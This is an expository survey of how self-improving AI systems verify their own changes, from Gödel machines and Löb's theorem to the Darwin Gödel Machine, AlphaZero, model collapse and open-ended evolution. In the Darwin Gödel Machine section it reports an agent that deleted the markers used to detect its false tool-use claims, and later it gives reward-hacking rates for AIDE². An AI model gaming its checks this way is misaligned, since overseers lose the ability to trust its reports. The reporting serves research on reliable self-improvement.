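The rules of Go determine who has won, so a Go program that changes its play can test the change by playing more games. A system that changes its own code or way of reasoning seldom has such a clear test. It still needs a verifier, a way to check whether an answer or a change is good. With a poor verifier, it can fail to improve even if it keeps generating good changes.

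Suppose one in 100 of the changes a system proposes would improve it, and its test passes 90 per cent of the good changes and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 90 good changes and 990 bad ones pass. Only about 8 per cent of the accepted changes are improvements, so unless most of the bad ones are harmless, the system gets worse. In general,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (pass rate of good changes / pass rate of bad changes).

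If the odds that a change is good are 1 to 99, passing the test raises them to 9 to 99. For half of the accepted changes to be good, the test would have to pass fewer than one bad change in 100. Three independent tests as good as this one would be enough, because together they multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and raise the share of good changes among those accepted to 88 per cent. But tests are rarely independent, and a change that exploits a flaw in a test will pass however often the system repeats that test.

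Minsky pointed out that the better a system already works, the more likely a change is to make it worse. If good changes become ten times rarer, fewer than 1 per cent of the changes that pass the single test above will be improvements. A test that was good enough at first may therefore become useless as the system improves.

### Proof before every change

Mathematical proof is the most demanding way to verify an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose self-referential formulas inspired its design.

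A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about its environment. Its usual goal is to maximize

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present, *T* is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value. The searcher looks for a piece of code together with a proof that running this code now leads to a higher *u* than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

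Leaving the machine as it is includes letting it search for something better. Suppose a machine has 100 seconds left and earns one point a second. A rewrite that takes ten seconds to install, then earns two points a second and ends the search, would bring in 180 points instead of 100. But if the search would find another rewrite in five seconds that also takes ten seconds to install but earns three points a second, waiting for it is worth 5 + 3 × 85 = 260 points. The first rewrite is then not an improvement on leaving the machine alone, and a machine with true axioms can't prove that it is. For this reason Schmidhuber calls any rewrite the machine carries out globally optimal, and the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum as a hill-climber can.

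This guarantee depends on the axioms and covers only what the machine can prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. He argues that people can't do much either when no proof exists, but people often adopt changes without proof, by trying them and keeping the ones that seem to work.

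### Löb's obstacle

A Gödel machine may have reason to replace its own proof searcher. A proof that everything the new searcher proves is true would help justify the change, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard to establish. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if the system proves it, the system can immediately prove that statement.

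To trust itself about a statement φ, the system has to prove "if the system proves φ, then φ is true". The argument that this already yields φ is short:

1. Let *L* be the sentence "if the system proves *L*, then φ is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write sentences of this kind.
2. If the system proves *L*, it can also prove that it has done so, and the two together give φ. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if the system proves *L*, then the system proves φ".
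3. Combined with the system's trust in itself about φ, this gives "if the system proves *L*, then φ is true".
4. That sentence is *L*. The system has now proved *L*, so by step 2 it can prove φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". A system that trusts itself about every statement can prove this one too, so it is inconsistent.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to agents that build successors much like themselves. Each agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It can't foresee every action that a successor following the same rule will take, so before building one it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. If the successor reasons with the same axioms, this amounts to the agent proving that its own reasoning is sound, which the theorem rules out.

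The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Let system 1 be ordinary arithmetic, and let each higher system add the axiom that everything the system below it proves is true. An agent that uses system 10 can trust a successor that uses system 9, which can trust one that uses system 8. After nine successors the chain reaches system 1 and stops.

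Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless chain of agents whose power to prove things never falls below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but remarks on their "nonstandard flavor". It also points out that such an agent can't affirm that even its unmodified reasoning was sound. If the agent required such a proof before relying on any reasoning, it couldn't rely on its current reasoning either, so the obstacle gives it no particular reason to stay as it is.

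Despite Löb's theorem, a machine can prove that a particular change is correct. For example, it can prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one in fewer steps, because this proof doesn't involve the truth of the machine's future proofs. A designer can also prevent a machine from changing some of its code, as Lenat did with Eurisko.

A machine can also work with less than certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the obstacle limits recursive self-improvement but doesn't rule it out.

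An agent that trusts its future self without any reason has a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button but doesn't mind which day it does so. Every day it trusts that it will press the button later, so it never does.

### No automatic gate is perfect

A gate is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can accept all improvements, and only improvements, across all possible programs.

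The proof resembles Putnam's argument against universal predictors. It starts with a program that answers a question wrongly and a candidate replacement that contains a copy of the gate. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then answers wrongly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it, so the gate makes a mistake in both cases. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

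It is easy to avoid either accepting bad changes or rejecting good ones, but harder to avoid both. A gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A gate that requires a proof, as the Gödel machine does, also never accepts a bad change as long as its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that in their setting it must miss infinitely many real improvements. This result doesn't set an upper limit on self-improvement, because a system can miss infinitely many improvements and still find infinitely many others. Moser and colleagues also say that their theorems don't imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

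### Testing in place of proof: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace proof with experiment because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests may help a program that uses one language model but hinder a program that uses another.

Their system is a coding agent, which is a language model combined with ordinary code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent can rewrite this surrounding code but not the model, which stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents, at first containing only one, and repeats four steps:

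1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive makes the system less dependent on any single test result. Agents with low scores stay in it and can still become parents. In the main run, two of the changes in the best agent's lineage lowered the score. The system can therefore accept a temporary loss, like Minsky's typist.

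Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. The system's changes to itself included a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

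In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and progress tapered off quickly. This is evidence that the improvements also helped the system make further improvements, at least for 80 rounds. But the system couldn't change the language model, the tests or the way it chose parents.

### How far to trust the scores

Testing many agents and picking the best exaggerates progress, because the winner's score is usually partly luck. If an agent solves half of its tasks on average, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The highest score among 80 such agents would be about 66 per cent by luck alone.

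The Polyglot results seem to show this effect. During the search, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best one scored 38.0 per cent. On the full set it scored 30.7 per cent, while the original agent's score hardly changed. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, which is still too large to attribute to luck. The improvements also carried over to other tests and models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

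SWE-bench Verified turned out to have faults. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had screened its 500 problems to make sure they were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

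Tests that reject correct solutions can hide a real improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Problems that the model saw in training can raise the score without any improvement in skill. This exposure can't by itself explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the system used the same model throughout. Better tools might have helped the model reproduce solutions it remembered, but the gain on Polyglot makes it unlikely that this explains the whole rise.

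An agent may also tamper with the test itself, much as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, described such a case when it announced the work. In a side experiment, the agents were supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

Moser and colleagues show that repeated testing can mislead even when nothing attacks the test. Imagine a program that can solve all ten tasks in a test, but always finishes just after the time limit, so it scores 0. A change lets it solve one task in time but leaves it unable to solve another, however long it runs. The change passes the test because the score rises to 1, but the program is worse because it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such changes, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks.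 Their remedy is to repeat the test occasionally with a much longer time limit.

### AlphaEvolve and the self-editing agents of 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs rather than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system's two main parts: a language model that varies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, that scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses.

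Matrix multiplication shows why a good evaluator is valuable. The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Anyone can check this by expanding the formulas, without knowing how the program found them. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software for training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, and DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The system made a small contribution to its own successor, though its engineers had to put the change into use.

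Evaluators can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. For example, someone who asks for the densest packing of circles must also specify that the circles may not overlap, or the program will stack them.

Several systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which based each change on a single agent's attempt at a single task, often a recent failure. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the mechanism that produces new agents as well as the code that solves tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) runs controlled comparisons of agents to find which inherited features help.

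The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family of descendants because, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains, the best agent at the moment isn't necessarily the one that can produce the best descendants. According to a theorem reported in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a system that knew the true value of this family-based measure could, under certain assumptions, do what a Gödel machine does. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the few descendants it has already tested.

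*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports the scores of such systems on subsets of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley–Gödel Machine solved 56.7 per cent of 60 tasks, and the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 78.3 per cent of them. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is better.

Darzi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using one set of tasks to choose among agents and a separate set to measure the winner, and by repeating each experiment twelve times. They compared a method that chose parents as the Huxley–Gödel Machine does with their own, which also used a simple formula to predict, before testing, which change to an agent's code would help.

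| Language model | Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley–Gödel selection | Selection with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The agents improved in every case, by about 4 to 8 points. Each run took more than 8,000 task attempts. The difference between the two methods is less certain. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, it was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Small differences are also hard to confirm when an agent improves itself in many small steps. By the formula for credit assignment, distinguishing an agent that solves 51 per cent of its tasks from one that solves 50 per cent requires testing each on about 20,000 tasks.

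*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², an agent for AI research that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do best on hidden tests. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements, among them a new search method and a better way to manage its memory. The improvements carried over to four benchmarks that it hadn't used for selection, including one on weather forecasting. On all four, its best version matched or beat a strong human-designed research agent.

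Seven improvements in eight days is impressive, but it leaves open whether more would have followed. Hiding the tests also didn't fully stop AIDE² from reward hacking in its other work, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that its rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent, which is still high for a system whose progress depends on scores.

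*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) observes that most of these systems decide whether to keep a change using either the model's own judgment or a single overall score. A single score can't show which part of the agent caused a failure, so systems that rely on one also face Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

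AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had a much better verifier. The system combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore about 800 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates are closer to the search's results and its predictions of the winner are closer to the actual outcome. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

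Samuel's program could check its scores only against its own other scores, but AlphaZero adjusts its estimates to match the results of its games. It started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for Go, also tested its own changes. A new network had to win at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best to replace it. The standard error for 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so a network only as good as the old one would pass about one time in 40. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continuously, and it still improved. Every game gave it an accurate signal, so it didn't need to check each change separately.

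Another advantage of self-play is that the test becomes harder as the program improves, because the opponent is a copy of the program. But the test covers only the kinds of play that the program produces. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in a similar way. Their program was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring it into a type of position that it misjudged. KataGo's training games had all been scored correctly under the rules of Go, but none of them had exposed this weakness.

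### Checking answers and writing them

A language model that learns from its own answers needs some way to pick out the good ones. This can work if checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 can take 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

Yuda Song and colleagues measured this difference for language models in 2024 and called it the generation-verification gap. They had a model answer questions and judge its own answers, then compared the accuracy of the answers it approved with that of all its answers. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. About 57 per cent of the approved answers are right, so the gap is 17 percentage points, and training the model on those answers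 should help. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and the model has nothing to learn from its own judgment.

On some tasks, the gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model, but on factual questions there was hardly any gap. A model that can't name the winner of an election usually can't recognize the right name either. When models trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap closed after two or three rounds, and their answers became less varied.

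R-Zero, a 2025 system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, shows how such a verifier can become less accurate. One copy of a model writes mathematical problems that are hard for another copy, which learns to solve them. The system treats the second copy's most frequent answer to each problem as the correct one. The model improved at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

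### Model collapse

If a model trains on its own output without selection, it loses information. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and reported it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

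When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly produces 1,000 words. The chance that the word doesn't occur is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the word is missing, a second model that only copies the frequencies in that output will never produce it, and neither will any later one.

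Shumailov's group found much less damage when 10 per cent of the original data stayed in every generation's training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in 2024 and kept all the earlier data, real and machine-made. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

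1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its value in the first generation. After ten generations, the error is ten times its first value in one case and at most 1.55 times in the other. They also avoided collapse in experiments with language models and image generators.

Replacing human data with unselected machine data causes model collapse, but using machine data doesn't have to. Keeping the human data prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model, and in Gerstgrasser's formula the later generations are still slightly worse than the first. To improve from its own output, a model needs a verifier that adds information by separating good answers from bad ones.

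### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers can often supply such a verifier for mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with the known solution or runs it against tests. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that pass and lowers the probability of answers that fail. Models trained this way score much higher, but researchers disagree about whether the training gives them new abilities.

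Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model a set number of attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

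An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

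Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' results, so Yue's group read the reasoning on very hard problems. On one benchmark, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. The group concluded that current training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, but doesn't extend its abilities beyond those of the original model. By contrast, they found that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by learning from a stronger model's output.

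Others reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems come in a suitable order.

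The two sides disagree less than it seems. Training can reward only answers the model produces, so the model will almost never learn from a problem it solves once in a million attempts. But suppose the problem has two steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. If it can practise the steps separately until it gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem 81 per cent of the time. Each stage only made existing behaviour more common, but the model now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before.

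Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. "Bounded by the original model" therefore means bounded by what that model can do in a realistic number of attempts. Their results are good evidence that the training methods they tested mostly sharpened existing abilities. They don't show that this is true of all such training, and the results on longer training and on the order of problems suggest that it isn't.

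### Where reliable verifiers exist

Formal mathematics has the most reliable verifier. A proof checker is a fairly small program that confirms each step of a proof follows from the rules. Moser and colleagues used one, Lean, to check their main theorems. The same checker works for easy and hard theorems, so a system that proves ever harder theorems doesn't need a better one. It does need some other way to decide which theorems are worth proving, a task at which AM failed.

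Board games have an exact verifier for each result. Speed is easy to measure, so a system can reliably tell whether a change makes a program faster, as long as it can also check that the output is still right. Tests for ordinary software cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Experiments can test scientific claims, but often slowly and at some expense. For the quality of an essay, the promise of a research idea or the effects of a policy over twenty years, the available verifiers are mostly human opinions, or models trained to predict them.

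A system can improve some verifiers by itself. Suppose an agent writes new tests for a program. It can insert 100 faults into the program and count how many the tests detect. If the old tests detect 60 and the new ones detect 85, the new ones are better, at least for faults of this kind. The agent still doesn't know how well the new tests detect faults it wouldn't have thought to insert.

To accept a new verifier, a system needs some way to judge it, which is another verifier. As with learned biases, this creates a regress, but the top level needn't limit improvement if it is sound and general enough, as a proof checker is. If the top level is the system's own opinion, an error there can pass into everything below it, and further checks by the same standard won't reveal it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks from outside the loop, such as a human judgment. Results from the world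 can also provide this check. For example, a model that forecasts rainfall can't influence the rain, so the next day's rainfall can be used to test whether a change to its forecasting method helped.

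## The argument that some minds have no limit on what they can learn

A verifier can only check ideas that a system has formed, so even a learner with a perfect verifier would be limited if there were some ideas it could never form. Hall's other arguments about universality concern limits of this kind, and most use examples from nature and history.

### The ceiling on animal learning

Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and house cats even house-train their kittens, but Hall sees a limit to the concepts each species can form. A chimpanzee, he writes, will never create "even a chimp-level AI", however long it works. The same argument can be made about people. Children learn quickly, but in phases such as language acquisition, which end and leave adults with a fairly fixed understanding of the world. Since no known mind can learn without limit, those who believe such a mind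 is possible have to show how it could work.

Animals show that an ability to learn can have a limit, but the argument is weaker when applied to people. One person starting with bare hands couldn't build a pocket calculator, let alone a human-level AI, so a lone human fails the same test as a chimpanzee. People do better than chimpanzees only because they work together over many generations. The lack of runaway improvement is evidence about how fast learning proceeds, not about whether it has a limit.

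Hall's first reply is Solomonoff induction, which suggests that no theorem could limit all learners to a fixed level but doesn't provide a learner that anyone can run. His second reply starts from living cells.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Hall points out that cells reproduce themselves but factories do not, so someone who knew only factories might wrongly conclude that self-reproduction is impossible. He suggests that people may be making the same mistake when they conclude, from programs that stalled, that no machine can improve itself without limit.

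In lectures in Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to explain how self-reproduction is possible. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He began with two observations that seem obvious but conflict. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated through evolution. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the new machine as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

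Von Neumann used "complication" to mean roughly how much a thing can do, though he admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach this size.

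His design is a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of parts, such as girders, switches, muscles and devices for joining and cutting. It has three units:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.

Let φ(X) be the description of a machine X. When A + B + C has φ(X), it works as follows:

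1. C makes B produce two copies of φ(X).
2. C makes A build X from one of the copies.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and cuts the two loose.

The product is X with its own description attached. If X is A + B + C, then the machine A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached produces an exact copy of itself, including the attached description. The design isn't circular, because von Neumann specified the three units before choosing X, and they work for any X.

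If the description had to cover everything in the offspring, it would have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

Offspring can also do more than their parents. Suppose A + B + C carries the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is a drill. The parent has no drill, but its offspring and all later generations do. A random change to the part of the description that covers the drill can produce a different drill, which later generations inherit. A change to the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

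### From copying to learning

Von Neumann's design disproves the claim that a maker must be more complicated than its product, but it doesn't explain where improvements come from. Somebody had to write the description of the drill and give it to the parent. The constructor follows any description it is given, good or bad, but a learner has to find a good one. Von Neumann left this problem open. The last of five questions he set himself was whether machines could evolve into more efficient ones, and he thought an answer would have limited relevance until someone defined "efficiency" more clearly.

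Hall imagines a "concept constructor" in the mind that adds to its own abilities as a young animal grows. The small animal takes smaller bites than the large one, but given time it could eat all the same food. Computers already have the main ingredient of von Neumann's design, since they can run a stored program or copy it as data. Programmers have long known how to write short programs that print their own code, but these programs learn nothing. Eurisko could rewrite its own heuristics, but it stalled. The analogy makes a threshold for learning conceivable but gives no reason to think one exists.

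A recent comparison also suggests that self-replication and endless novelty are separate. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) examined 262,144 rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. The correlation between self-replication and open-endedness scores was practically zero (−0.002). The open-endedness scores are a crude measure, because they came from an image model that rates how novel the patterns look.

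### Evolution as a search that hasn't stopped

Hall's next argument compares evolution with AM. Both search for something useful, build on what they find, and then face a larger space to search. By this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and he thinks programmers could probably adapt it. He quotes McCarthy, who found it hard to see how small genetic changes could produce so many interesting changes in animals. Lisp gave AM a similar advantage, but only while AM's definitions were short.

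Programs that simulate evolution have had trouble reproducing this. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in 1992, short programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for a computer's time and memory. Some soon evolve into parasites, which use other programs' code to reproduce. But according to *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, most of the diversity arises early in a run. A 24-hour run produced 1,660 kinds of organism, and half of these showed only 103 distinct kinds of behaviour.

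*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that neither Tierra nor Avida, a similar system, shows open-ended evolution, probably because their organisms soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. It estimates the complexity of 26 Tierra organisms using two measures. On one of them, the most complex organism, which was present at the start, scored 70, and the last to appear scored 26. Maley adds in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that new species in Tierra mostly replace old ones, and that few species after the first parasites use a resource that nothing else was using.

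These failures support Hall's view that biological evolution has something the programs lack. It may be a better way to search, as he supposes, or a richer world. Maley notes that most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth still goes unused, whereas simulated organisms typically fill their world and use all its energy.

### Measuring open-endedness

To compare evolving systems, researchers need a way to tell continuing innovation from mere change. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, do this by measuring how long things survive. If four families of animals have existed for 10, 20, 30 and 40 million years, the diversity is 4, the total activity is 100 and the mean activity is 25. Another statistic measures whether new families keep appearing and lasting. For artificial systems, they also run a "neutral shadow", which has the same number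 of births and deaths as the real run but selects at random which organisms reproduce and die. Organisms in the real run that last longer than chance would explain are probably well adapted.

Evolution counts as unbounded if useful novelties keep appearing and total activity keeps growing. The fossil record passed this test, but Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would pass.

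Maley then built a toy model that arguably passed the test for open-ended evolution. Its parasites have 32-bit patterns and live on a grid of 65,536 hosts, whose patterns never change. The better a parasite matches its host, the fitter it is. The model's activity kept growing until he stopped it, when half the grid was full. Yet the model has an obvious limit, because no parasite can match more than 32 bits. Maley concluded from this "underwhelming success" that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures.

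The test can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Maley defines a quantity *f*(*t*) as unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time *t*, does not approach zero as *t* grows. Diversity that grew as √*t* would eventually pass every level, reaching 1,000 after a million steps and a million after 10¹² steps. But √*t*/*t* approaches zero, so this growth would count as bounded under the test.

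In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reports that his simulation Geb also passed the test. Its agents have evolving neural networks and live on a grid of 400 squares, where they can mate with or kill each other. Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test, revised the neutral comparison, and found that Geb still passed. Later work found that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals grows with the logarithm of the size of the world and its networks. If doubling both adds a certain amount of complexity, adding ten times that amount requires making both 1,024 times as large.

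Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, concluded that artificial models had not yet matched the open-endedness of biological evolution. A basic difficulty in measuring it, they write, is that researchers can count only the kinds of things they have specified in advance. Researchers can define a huge space of possibilities and start the system in one corner, but this works only until the system has used up the space. The novelty must also be interesting, since one simple model they discuss endlessly produced new entities that were statistically much the same.

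Recent work hasn't settled these questions. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach plateaus in complexity, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a proposal that depends on the model used to describe a system. Under this proposal, an open-ended system must continually force changes to the model itself or to the concepts used to build it, and changes the model already allows for count only as variation.

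*TerraLingua* (2026) studies open-endedness in populations of language-model agents that have no preset objectives, and has the same problem of having to choose in advance what to measure. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) argues that neural-network scores guide the search for novelty well but don't explain it, and proposes a measure from physics instead.

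*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that unlimited rewards and infinitely many possible actions aren't enough for an agent to keep learning forever. Suppose an agent may name any number and receives that many points. It can always score higher, but once it has learned that bigger numbers earn more points, it has nothing left to learn.

Evolution on Earth remains the best example of a search that has kept going, although it must have some ceiling. Maley points out that the number of molecules on the planet limits the diversity of life. Benton and Emerson, in *How Did Life Become So Diverse?*, argue that life's long-term diversification probably doesn't follow a simple path towards equilibrium, so the limit may be far away. Diversity is also different from ability, and much of life is still single-celled. As Hall acknowledges, the argument from evolution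 doesn't directly show that any individual mind is universal.

### What people can tell from their own minds

Many people feel they could learn anything given enough time. Hall compares such a person to a computer that would be universal if not for its slow speed and short memory. He also gives the objection that people can't notice the ideas they are unable to have.

His example of four-dimensional objects shows that people can overcome some apparent limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but it is easy to work out that it has 16 corners, because a square has 4 and a cube has 8. People can learn a great deal about something they can't picture. But the example doesn't show that they can get around every limit this way, and feeling able to learn anything is poor evidence that they can.

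Hall finds stronger evidence in the difference between people and their closest relatives. He puts the chimpanzee population at about 100,000, roughly the number of people born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, but he says their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He warns that his source on Neanderthals was already out of date in 2007. He argues that the human result is so different that it needs a qualitative explanation, which a general, unlimited ability to learn would provide.

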